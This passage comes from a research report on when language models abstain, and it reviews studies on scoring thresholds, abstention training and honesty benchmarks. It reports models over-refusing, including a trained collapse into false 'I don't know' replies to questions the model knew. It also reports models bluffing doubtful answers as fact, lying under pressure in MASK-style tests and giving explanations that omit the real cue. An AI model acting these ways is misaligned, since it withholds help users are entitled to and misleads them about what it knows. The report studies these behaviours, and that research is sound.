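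Moon also tested whether the models abstained on the right questions. For every 100 abstentions, they withheld about 7 more correct answers than if they had abstained on the answers they rated least likely to be true. This result varied widely between checkpoints and changed with the grading method, so it is much less certain than the finding that models ignore the threshold.

### Do larger models comply better?

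The models in Moon's main test are small, and larger models respond more to a stated rule in some experiments. Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B the multiple-choice version of SimpleQA with stated thresholds from 0 to 100%. They told each model to privately estimate the probability that its answer was right, and to choose a fifth option if that probability was below the threshold. The fifth option was to ask an all-knowing model for advice, which models may choose more readily than an option that only admits ignorance.

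Models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, and the answers GPT-4o still gave became more accurate. As in the test without a stated threshold, a model's confidence when forced to answer helped predict which questions it would decline. These results are better evidence that models use the threshold to decide when to answer than a change in the abstention rate alone would be.

GPT-4o nevertheless departed a long way from the stated rule. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a curve to its decisions, which gives the confidence at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain:

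required confidence = (stated threshold + 97.6)/1.80

When the stated threshold rose from 10% to 50%, the confidence GPT-4o needed to answer rose from about 60% to 82%, an increase of only 22 points. By the same calculation, DeepSeek's required confidence would rise by 38 points, close to the correct 40, and Gemma's by 61.

The excess caution is most obvious at low thresholds. With four options, at least one must have a probability of 25% or more, so a model that follows the rule should never abstain at a threshold of 10%. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at that threshold. The formula's confidence values come from answer probabilities that the researchers calibrated, so GPT-4o's own estimates may have been lower. But lower estimates would justify these abstentions only if they made it likely that none of the options was right.

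The wording of the prompt affected Gemma's abstention too. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on under 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's result therefore shows that it can respond to a threshold, but doesn't show that it will do so under every reasonable wording.

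*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of newer models, which abstained at nearly the same rate whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. The test gave ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, with stated penalties of up to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. Also telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

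Wang and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence, then applied the correct threshold to the stated values themselves. The table gives results on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more, with each score divided by 1 + L to make different penalties comparable. Abstaining on every question again scores 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the threshold applied afterwards |
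|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% | −0.80 | −0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

All ten models improved, so their stated confidence contained information that they had not used when deciding whether to answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can often estimate their own uncertainty but don't act on it. The table only partly supports this, because every score is still negative after the correction. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average, so a model that followed such estimates perfectly would still answer far too often. On GPQA Diamond, where stated confidence was more accurate, most models had positive scores averaged over all penalties after the correction, but most of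 those scores were already positive without it.

Differences between the prompts may explain why these models responded less to their instructions than Kumaran and colleagues' models did. Kumaran and colleagues stated the confidence threshold for answering, whereas these models were given only a penalty and had to work out the threshold from it. The prompt also asked for the model's "best answer", which could discourage abstention even though it allowed the reply "ABSTAIN". Nobody has varied these features one at a time on the same large models.

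Two other studies support the idea that part of the difficulty is converting stakes into a decision. According to Moon's review of earlier work, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu et al., 2025) found that frontier models refused more multiple-choice questions as the stated penalty grew, but still departed from the policy that would have earned the most points. The models chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. *I-CALM* found that selective answering depended far more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for errors.

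*I-CALM* seems to conflict with Moon's results. The stated threshold in the rubric is also the reward for abstaining, and raising it had almost no effect. Moon suggests that models respond to whether abstaining earns a reward, but not much to the size of the reward. This would also fit the large effect of offering "I abstain" as a reply.

Moon tested eight further open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In the three families tested at two sizes, the larger model was more responsive when it was given the probability. Responsiveness was 0.46 for Qwen3-14B and 0.15 for Qwen3-8B, based on only 20 questions. But when Qwen3-14B had to decide about its own answers with the extra line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention by only 3.4 points.

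A model can also score better without following the scoring rule more closely. OLMo 2 32B scored +0.33 at a threshold of 75% in the original wording, well above the score for always abstaining. But its abstention rate was nearly the same at a threshold of 50% (40%) as at 90% (37%). That rate happened to suit the penalty at 75%, as with the hypothetical models that each led at one penalty.

Larger models therefore seem more likely to respond to a scoring rule in the right direction, but neither size nor more reasoning ensures that they follow the number in it. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored better with reasoning in Wang and colleagues' test, but at high penalties its decisions matched its stated confidence only 12% of the time, compared with 18% without reasoning. All the models in these experiments are older than the current leaders on AA-Omniscience, so their scores are a poor guide to how those newer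 models would do.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

An operator can decide which answers to release instead of relying on the model to follow the rule. In Moon's version, the model always gives its best guess. In a new chat, it then receives the question with that answer and judges whether the answer is true or false. The probability it assigns to "true" serves as a confidence score. Moon used questions with known answers to convert each score into an estimated chance of being right, and released an answer only if that estimate exceeded the threshold.

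This guarantees that a higher threshold never leads to more answers. The table compares it with the models' own decisions when the prompt contained the "I abstain" line. A right answer scores 1 and an abstention scores 0. The values of c are new calculations from averages over the 12 checkpoints, so they are approximate.

| Threshold t | Who decides | Questions answered | Accuracy of those answers | Score per question | c |
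|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Model | 7% | 82% | +0.05 | 1.6 |
| 50% | External threshold | 46% | 71% | +0.18 | 0.1 |
| 75% | Model | 9% | 84% | +0.03 | 1.5 |
| 75% | External threshold | 17% | 82% | +0.05 | 1.1 |
| 90% | Model | 8% | 81% | −0.05 | 1.5 |
| 90% | External threshold | 4% | 89% | +0.01 | 1.9 |

The models' c stayed at about 1.5 regardless of the rule, while the external threshold moved it from 0.1 to 1.9. The gain was clear at a threshold of 50%. At 75%, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and at 90% both methods scored close to 0.

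The advantage at 50% seems to come from placing the threshold better rather than from recognising right answers better. When Moon compared the two methods on the same number of answered questions, the external scores did not select clearly more accurate answers. A perfect selector would have scored about 0.47 at every threshold, because about 47% of the models' answers were correct. The external method achieved roughly 40% of that score at the lowest threshold and about 2% at the highest. When errors are penalised heavily, placing the threshold correctly can't make up for a weak ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

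The method also depends on having labelled questions that resemble the ones users will ask. When Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 75%, the system answered 29% of the questions and scored below 0, about 0.28 points per question worse than the models' own decisions with the extra line. This is probably because the same confidence score corresponds to a lower chance of being right on PopQA's more obscure subjects.

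The conversion did less harm in the other direction. When fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it was too cautious, but it still beat the models' own decisions at a threshold of 50% and made no clear difference at 75%. An operator who is unsure what users will ask may therefore do better to fit the conversion on harder questions than on easier ones, though the evidence comes from a single pair of datasets.

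Skipping the conversion is worse, with an average result of about −0.4 per question when using the raw scores and a threshold of 75%. The external method also requires an extra query for every answer, including the ones it withholds.

### Users who never state a penalty

Someone who asks a chatbot for a person's birthday doesn't state a penalty for a wrong answer. A model could follow every open rubric and still guess when it doesn't know the answer in ordinary conversation, where it has to infer how much a mistake matters. Open rubrics therefore can't replace tests with no stated penalty.

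But organizations that deploy models can state a rule more easily than their users can. A hospital or law firm can put a threshold in the system prompt once, and it applies to every conversation. An open rubric therefore tests something these organizations may do. The results so far suggest that they should measure how the model responds to several thresholds, in their own wording, before relying on any of them.

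Open rubrics also help to interpret tests without a stated penalty. If a model guesses too often in ordinary use but abstains correctly when the prompt states the scoring rule, it can adjust when it abstains and needs a better default. If it guesses too often even with the rule in the prompt, changing the default may make it abstain more, but an operator still won't be able to instruct it to be more or less cautious depending on the stakes.

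The test is useful for this purpose only if the threshold varies while the rest of the prompt stays the same. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change consistently with the threshold, and how the questions it answers compare with the same number of questions selected by confidence. A separate run with no scoring rule would show the default behavior most users encounter.

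## What does training a model to abstain change?

Many models follow a scoring rule in the prompt poorly, so developers have reason to train them to abstain. This training can add knowledge, make the model better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones, or only change how confident it must be before it answers. A lower error rate could result from any of these changes.

Counts of right and wrong answers before and after training help narrow down what changed. If training turned model A into model C, its right and wrong answers would both fall by half. An equal proportional fall like this means that training raised the threshold for answering, but did not make the model abstain more selectively on questions it would get wrong.

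If training reduces wrong answers faster than right ones, the model is withholding its weaker answers, but it may already have been able to identify them before training. A model with that ability would show the same pattern just by abstaining more often, which moves it along its existing ROC curve. To show that training raised the curve, researchers need to measure forced-answer accuracy before and after training, which would also reveal any change in knowledge.

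### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

R-Tuning, a method from 2023, finds the training questions that a model gets wrong, replaces their reference answers with "I don't know", and fine-tunes the model to reproduce the edited answers. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of R-Tuning as a baseline. This version samples 256 answers to each question and replaces the reference answer only if all 256 are wrong.

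The models were trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested both with and without retrieved documents. The table gives closed-book results for Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG. H, FA, d′ and c were calculated for this report on the assumption that every version would get 35.3% right if forced to answer. That was the score of a version trained only to answer correctly, which answered 99.8% of the questions.

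| Version | Right | Wrong | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.6% | 48.1% | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.5 | −0.9 |
| R-Tuning | 14.5% | 21.9% | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.2 | +0.3 |
| TruthRL | 24.9% | 8.7% | 0.71 | 0.13 | 1.6 | +0.3 |

R-Tuning cut right answers by 53% and wrong ones by 54%, so on these questions it seems to have raised the model's threshold for answering without distinguishing questions it could answer correctly from those it couldn't. But training may also have removed some of the knowledge behind the missing right answers. After ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers, the model always answered but got only 24.3% right. If R-Tuning lowered forced-answer accuracy to the same level, its d′ would be about 0.8, and fewer of its abstentions would be over-refusals.

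R-Tuning's results also varied between datasets and models. On HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, the same Qwen model's wrong answers fell by 86% and its right ones by 52%, so it was more likely to withhold wrong answers than right ones. With Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, wrong answers fell by only 11% and right ones by 36%, which is worse than abstaining at random.

A result on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, is hard to interpret for the same reason. After R-Tuning, a model that had solved 83.0% of the problems abstained on 91.3% and solved 2.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning also reduced the share solved, to 16.3%, so the training may have damaged the model's ability to work through the problems. In that case, many of the abstentions were justified, even though the result looks like extreme over-refusal.

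### Separate rewards for right, wrong and abstained replies

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to each training question, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. TruthRL gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If one sampled reply to a question is an abstention and the rest are wrong, the abstention scores highest, so the model learns to abstain on that question. If one reply is right, the model learns to prefer that answer to abstaining.

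This reward has a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, so a model that maximises the reward answers when its answer is more likely to be right than wrong. Replacing the three scores with two, 1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, nearly eliminated abstention. Qwen then got 35.3% of the CRAG questions right and 64.5% wrong. Only the reward differed, so this comparison is more direct evidence that rewards cause bluffing than a comparison of models from different developers.

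TruthRL and R-Tuning gave Qwen similar thresholds but, on the assumption above, very different discrimination. TruthRL's estimated d′ is between about 1.4 and 1.9 for any forced-answer accuracy from 32% to 40%. It is harder to tell how much of this discrimination Qwen had before training. If forced-answer accuracy is 32%, a single ROC curve with a slope of 0.56 could pass through the points from before and after training, so TruthRL might only have moved the threshold. At 35.3%, a single curve would need a slope of about 0.3, well below the slopes found for other models.

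The evidence of better discrimination is stronger for Llama 3.1 8B. TruthRL reduced the model's wrong answers on CRAG from 44.5% to 16.3%, while its correct answers fell only from 40.1% to 38.7%. If forced-answer accuracy is again taken from the version trained only to answer correctly (42.8%), d′ rises from about 0.8 to 1.9. One curve could fit both points only if its slope were about 0.2.

Changing the reward for abstaining mostly moves the threshold. In runs where Llama also received retrieved documents, it abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions when an abstention earned −0.5, 0 and 0.5 points, respectively. Over the same range, c rose from about −1.1 to −0.4, while the estimated d′ showed no consistent trend (1.3, 1.6 and 1.2).

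Training with a larger penalty for errors makes a model more cautious. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics for each penalty. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's results, show how each copy scores at two penalties.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
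| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | **0.81** | 0.25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 0.60 | **0.35** |

The copy trained with a penalty of 1 avoided nearly half of the errors but lost about one right answer per hundred problems. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 avoided 3.5 more errors per hundred but lost another 25 right answers. That trade is worthwhile if each error warrants a 10-point penalty, but for any user with lower stakes, most of those extra abstentions are over-refusals.

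### How a penalty can lead to total abstention

If the penalty for wrong answers is high and right answers are scarce, most of the answers a model gives during training lose points, so abstaining is the easiest way to improve its average score. Once the model abstains on nearly every question, training rarely reinforces the answers that would have earned points.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, analyse this process mathematically. Suppose a model answers a question with probability a, and its answer would be right with probability p. Its expected score is

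a × [p − L(1 − p)]

Training doesn't adjust a directly. It adjusts an internal score v, which a standard S-shaped function converts into a. A small change in v changes the expected score at the rate

a(1 − a) × [p − L(1 − p)]

The factor a(1 − a) falls from 0.25 when a is 0.5 to about 0.001 when a is 0.001. At the lower value, training barely changes the model's behaviour, even on a question where answering would be better than abstaining.

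Developers usually add a second term that penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. In its usual form, this term's effect on v contains the same factor a(1 − a), so at total abstention it disappears along with the reward signal and does not pull the model back.

A model uses the same parameters for all questions, so training that lowers its willingness to answer hard questions can also make it stop answering easy ones it knows. If it could adjust its willingness separately for each question, losing points on hard questions would not affect easy ones. In this analysis, collapse also requires that answering everything would lose points on average. The average score therefore rises toward zero as the model collapses, and a developer who looks only at the score will see steady improvement.

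Che and colleagues then produced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B by training it on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions. They tracked 500 separate questions that the model could answer reliably. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to below 0.01. When forced to answer, the model still got 94–97% right, so its knowledge was almost intact even though its hit rate on these questions had fallen nearly to zero.

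The reward signal from the hard questions caused the collapse. When the researchers removed only that signal in a control run, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps, stayed that way for about 6,000 steps and then recovered on most of the questions. The researchers had built the training mixture to make answering everything a poor strategy for earning reward, and the model's first token determined whether it answered or refused. Models that refuse in free text may behave differently.

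TruthRL did not collapse. Che and colleagues suggest that its training questions may have been easy enough, or its retrieved documents helpful enough, for answering every question to bring a positive reward on average. That explanation fits the closed-book results poorly, since the version that nearly always answered got 29 more wrong than right per hundred CRAG questions. TruthRL's low penalty and free-form replies may also have helped prevent collapse.

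When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on every puzzle. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 but on only 10% by step 300, so a developer who stopped that run early could have mistaken a temporary collapse for a lasting one.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for over-refusal, in which the model should be able to correctly answer less than a share t of the questions it declines at threshold t. This test is too easy to pass. A model that could answer 40% of questions correctly but declines all of them at a threshold of 50% passes, even though it withholds every right answer. Counting the right answers withheld, as Che and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

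### Training one model for many thresholds

A model trained with a fixed penalty has a single built-in level of caution. To make it adjustable, researchers can put a different threshold in each training prompt and score the reply accordingly. One such reward comes from Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* For a stated threshold t, a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong answer earns −t and an abstention earns 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is

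p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t

Answering therefore pays only when p is greater than t, the same policy that a penalty of t/(1 − t) favours.

Early attempts to train this policy mostly failed. Wu and colleagues used the equivalent penalty on mathematics problems and found that Qwen3-4B abstained about as often whatever the threshold in the prompt, even at 0, where abstaining can never score higher than answering. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model with penalties from 0 to 10 in the prompt, and its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points across that range. The abstention rates of their separately trained models spanned 34 points.

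*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the first failure to how GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, scales rewards. GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of replies from each reply's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model writes eight replies to a question, of which four are wrong and four are abstentions.

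| Stated threshold | Reward for a wrong answer | Rewards after subtracting the average | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | +0.5 for abstaining, −0.5 for a wrong answer | +1, −1 |
| 90% | −9 | +4.5 for abstaining, −4.5 for a wrong answer | +1, −1 |

The penalty is nine times as large in the second row, but after the division the training signal is identical. The size of the penalty affects the signal only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these were rare. Che and colleagues conclude similarly, by a different route, that when a model rarely answers, this division makes every penalty act like a penalty of 1, which moves the threshold to 50%.

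Without the division, very large penalties can dominate training and make it unstable. He and colleagues therefore start with the full penalties and gradually shrink all the rewards at high thresholds, which leaves the best policy unchanged. With this method, as the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, Qwen3-4B's abstention rate over eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. Its accuracy when forced to answer stayed close to the level reached with ordinary training.

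Tests by He and colleagues also help explain the weak response that Terven and colleagues found in Qwen3-14B, where raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of TriviaQA questions answered by only about 2 percentage points. Terven and colleagues had already removed the division, but their reward of 1 − t or −t is the fully shrunken version. When He and colleagues used that version throughout training, their model also failed to distinguish the thresholds. The division may not explain the weak response in *Honesty over Accuracy* either, since that paper's logic-puzzle runs used an algorithm without it.

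The successful method worked much less well on obscure facts. For the larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the accuracy of the answers given on SimpleQA Verified fell short of the stated target by 37 percentage points on average, the same as after ordinary training. This implies that about 9% of the answers it gave were right, barely more than the 8.3% it got right when forced to answer every question. The model abstained more, which improved its score, but it was hardly any better at choosing which questions to answer. On AA-Omniscience, roughly 30% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 20% when it had to answer everything, so there it had some ability to pick the questions it could answer correctly.

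He et al. suggest that errors on SimpleQA mostly reflect missing knowledge, which leaves little room for improvement. But missing knowledge alone doesn't explain the result, because a model can know little and still be good at telling which questions it can answer.

Supervised training has given mixed results. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 2,276 questions with stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. The training examples included an answer only if its estimated chance of being right exceeded the threshold. The model then answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, an unseen threshold that should have led to more answers because it was lower. At 75%, also unseen, it answered 1% of questions. It over-refused, withholding about 94% of the right answers with estimated probabilities above 75%.

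Training on four thresholds improved this. The share of questions the model answered fell steadily from 64% at a threshold of 30% to 5% at 75%, and the model scored above 0 at the unseen thresholds of 40% and 60%. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made both versions answer about 93% of questions at a threshold of 75%, because the training had tied abstention to a particular wording. In a single run on Qwen2.5-7B, the two-threshold method scored +0.09 at the unseen threshold of 75%, up from −0.05 before training, so its failure on OLMo 3 does not extend to every model.

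### Rewarding accurate stated confidence

Another approach is to make the model answer every question during training and also state its confidence. An operator can then withhold answers below any cut-off. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give a right answer with stated confidence s a reward of 1 − (1 − s)² and a wrong answer −s². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

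p² − (s − p)²

The model does best by stating its true probability, s = p, which earns p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the score also rewards giving the answer most likely to be right. The extra point for a right answer creates this second incentive. Without it, as Che and colleagues note, a model with a 30% chance of being right could score better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

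Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions after removing some of the supporting paragraphs. The table compares AUCs after training with this reward and after ordinary training that rewards correct answers.

| Training | Source of confidence | HotpotQA | Average of six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Stated by the model | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary | Probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.60 |
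| Ordinary | Separately trained classifier | 0.65–0.66 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Confidence reward | Stated by the model | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA was nearly the same with both kinds of training (62–63%). The AUC of the stated confidence rose from 0.50 to 0.69, but the ordinary model's answer probabilities already had an AUC of 0.72. On this dataset, the model may only have learned to report information it already had. On the other six datasets, stated confidence after the new training outperformed every alternative, which suggests a real gain.

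Wu and colleagues arrive at the same reward by averaging a threshold-based reward over all possible thresholds. They trained Qwen3-4B only on mathematics, then tested it on SimpleQA. The AUC of its stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.70, while its accuracy fell from 6.2% to 5.8%, so the training had added no facts. The training included no factual questions, so the model can't simply have memorised which topics it tends to get wrong.

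The reward does not guarantee that a model will distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Moon also trained OLMo 3 to state the estimated probability that its answer was right. Two of the three trained versions stated 29% for about 99% of their answers. This reduced their calibration error, because the original model had stated probabilities close to 100% for everything, but the new probabilities barely indicated which answers were right.

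The model cannot collapse into abstention because it always answers during training. Che and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model to answer correctly and give accurate confidence estimates, using the same mixture of questions that had produced the collapse. After training, the system released answers to 98% of the questions the model could answer reliably. A simple classifier read the confidence from the model's internal activations, so the experiment did not test whether the model could state its confidence in words.

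The same comparisons are harder for frontier models, because their developers don't release matching versions with and without training to abstain. Wu and colleagues found that stated confidence on SimpleQA had an AUC of 0.84 for GPT-5, 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning, 0.66 for Grok 4 and 0.56 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These differences could come from training on confidence, from other training or from what the models know.

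### Can training improve discrimination itself?

Some evidence suggests that models have information about their errors that they don't use. In the experiment by Terven and colleagues, a second copy of Qwen3-14B learned from 8,000 labelled examples to judge the original model's answers. On the same TriviaQA answers, its AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the original model. Fitting the original model's scores to the same labels did not produce this gain, so better calibration was not the cause.

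At a threshold of 65%, the trained judge and the original model's calibrated scores released about the same share of answers.

| Who selects the answers | Questions answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, calibrated scores | 40.2% | 31.0% | 9.2% |
| Trained judge | 40.9% | 34.3% | 6.6% |

The judge released more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is clear evidence of better discrimination. The reinforcement learning runs in the same study took twelve times as long in total, and the differences between their variants were too uncertain to show that any change helped. But the judge's advantage didn't fully carry over to Natural Questions. Its AUC was still higher than the original model's (0.79 against 0.65), but its average score was slightly lower than the score for abstaining on every question.

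A judge trained on labelled examples might also succeed just by learning which topics are hard. Moon tested this by training OLMo 3 on another model's labels, and it chose which questions to answer about as well as when trained on its own. He concluded that it had learned which questions are generally difficult. On Qwen2.5-7B, the model's own labels worked slightly better. Learning which questions are difficult still helps a model avoid errors, but this may fail when users ask about unfamiliar subjects.

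Yona and colleagues doubt that training can go much further, because some errors may leave no trace inside the model for it to report. Moon cites work by Orgad and colleagues (2025) as evidence that hidden states, the activations inside a model, contain additional information about errors. Yona and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that classifiers trained on hidden states generalise poorly. These claims can both be true if the signs of error differ from one kind of question to another.

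The training results so far fit a limited version of each view. Training has raised poor AUCs on factual questions to between about 0.70 and 0.85, the range that good methods already reached without it. None of these studies reached 0.95 on obscure facts, the level at which a model that abstains would withhold few right answers. But on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the confidence reward raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.96, perhaps because a model can check its reasoning but not a remembered date.

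A more decisive experiment would train the best available classifier to predict a model's errors from its hidden states, before and after the model learns to abstain. If the classifier's AUC stayed the same while the model's own abstentions became more accurate, the model would have learned to use information it already had. If the AUC also rose on subjects absent from the abstention training, with forced-answer accuracy unchanged, the training would have created new information about the model's errors.

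## When is a wrong answer dishonest, and can hedging replace abstaining?

Wrong answers can differ in honesty even though a grader marks them all incorrect. A model may give a false date because everything it learned points to that date, because it picked one of several dates that seemed about equally likely, or because the prompt rewards it for contradicting what it states under neutral questioning.

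| Wrong answer | How to recognise it | Is it dishonest? |
|---|---|---|
| Confident error | The model gives the same answer every time, with high confidence | No |
| Doubtful answer stated flatly | The model's answers vary or its confidence is low, but the wording expresses no doubt | Disputed |
| Contradiction | The model consistently gives a different answer to neutral questions | Usually, unless the prompt changed or confused its beliefs |

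Yona and colleagues call confident errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix. The number of such errors is hard to determine because it depends on the instructions. When Kim and colleagues asked two models only for answers, 36% of the models' errors persisted under every rephrasing without any sign of doubt. After they added an instruction inviting "I don't know", that share fell to 4%, while the share that persisted with expressed doubt rose from 2% to 32%.

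Many of the persistent errors may therefore have been uncertain answers stated without hedging. But an error was reclassified if the model expressed doubt in even one variation, and giving a model the option to abstain can make it abstain more often, even on questions it would answer correctly.

### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending the listener to accept it as true. They measure accuracy by comparing a model's belief with the truth, and honesty by comparing its statement with its belief. A model that sincerely repeats a false date is inaccurate but honest.

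The benchmark has 1,500 examples, each about a checkable fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some goal. The researchers also ask about the fact neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no questions they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. A second language model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claims. Evasive replies and examples without a belief don't count as lies, and the honesty score is the share of examples without a lie.

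Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The scoring may explain part of the fall, because only a model with a consistent belief can be counted as lying, and larger models had consistent beliefs more often. A model with no consistent beliefs would score 100% for honesty.

MASK can't be used to determine whether bluffing on an ordinary factual question is dishonest. The chatbot that gave three different birthdays for the same researcher would count as having no belief, so none of its dates would be a lie. A model that gave the same false date every time wouldn't count as lying either, because its statement would match its belief.

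### Deception or confusion?

A model may also contradict itself without lying. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings, some of them from MASK. They first looked for answers given under pressure that conflicted with the model's neutral answer. GPT-5, given the full facts, then reviewed these candidates under the rule that "Honest mistakes or uncertainty are not lies."

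The review changed about 25% of the labels. In the setting that tested whether models favour their own earlier statements, 46% of the labels were unstable. After a hint about the user's opinion, some answers had changed at random, both toward and away from that opinion, so counting every change toward it as a lie would have overstated how often models deceived.

Hopkins and colleagues discuss two other reasons a false answer may not be dishonest. A role may change what a model treats as true, so a model playing a drug company's spokesperson might say something false without contradicting what it believes in that role. A model may also have no access to the cause of its answer. In one setting, a star marked one of the answer options, and some models chose that option but didn't mention the star when explaining their choice. The explanation was false, but the model may have been inventing a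 plausible reason rather than hiding the real one.

The study's rules also count it as a lie when a model denies knowing something despite clear evidence that it does, so an over-refusal could be dishonest too. In Che and colleagues' experiment, the model that collapsed into abstention still knew the answers to nearly all the familiar questions. Its "I don't know" to those questions was false, although a habit acquired in training explains it better than an intention to deceive.

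### Is a low threshold dishonest?

A model with a low threshold for answering states doubtful answers without qualification. In a quiz, a wrong answer is often penalized no more than silence, and everyone expects contestants to guess. A user who asks for a best guess also gets what they wanted when the model guesses. On this view, the threshold is a policy about when to answer, and setting it badly is a mistake about the user's needs, not a lie.

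The opposing argument is that a flat statement conveys confidence as well as content. Someone who reads "She was born in 1961" will normally assume there are good grounds for the date. If the model would give another year in four attempts out of ten, the sentence misrepresents the model's confidence, even if 1961 is correct. On this view, a bluff is equally dishonest whether or not the answer turns out to be right.

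One could reply that whether a threshold is honest depends on what the listener has been led to expect. An unhedged answer with a 40% chance of being right misleads a listener who expects such answers to be right 90% of the time, but not one who knows that the model always guesses. Model A from the opening example could then be honest in a quiz and dishonest in a pharmacy with the same threshold. Much of the responsibility would lie with the developer, whose product design and advertising shape what users expect.

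This reply seems right but incomplete, because it would let a developer excuse any threshold with a general warning that the chatbot makes mistakes. Such a warning describes average accuracy but doesn't identify the weak answers. If model A can distinguish its weak answers from its strong ones, wording them all the same way hides useful information from the user. Otherwise, there is little to disclose beyond the average. So whether guessing conceals anything depends on how well the model makes this distinction, as well as on its threshold.

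### Matching the wording to the uncertainty

Yona and colleagues' proposal that models express their uncertainty relies on a narrower definition of hallucination than the one used so far. They count only confident errors as hallucinations and treat a suitably hedged error as a hypothesis. Kim and colleagues define hallucination similarly. They surveyed 24 researchers who had written hallucination papers, and 23 agreed that hallucination should be separated from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work.

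Under this proposal, called faithful uncertainty, the confidence that an answer's wording conveys should match the model's internal confidence. To measure internal confidence, researchers ask the same question repeatedly:

internal confidence = 1 − share of repeated answers that contradict the answer

The conveyed confidence is the probability that a reader would give the answer based on its wording alone, which in practice a language model estimates. For a reply with several claims, the score is

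faithfulness = 1 − average of |conveyed confidence − internal confidence|

Suppose a model gives an architect's birth year as 1961 in six of ten attempts and other years in the rest, so its internal confidence in 1961 is 60%. The table assumes that an unhedged statement conveys 95% confidence and that 60 of 100 such answers are right.

| Reply | Conveyed confidence | Faithfulness | Result on 100 such questions |
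|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffed: "She was born in 1961." | 95% | 0.65 | 60 right and 40 wrong, all stated as fact |
| Hedged: "I think it was 1961, but I'm not sure." | 60% | 1.00 | 60 right and 40 wrong, all marked as doubtful |
| Withheld: "I don't know." | None | Undefined | No errors, but 60 right answers lost |

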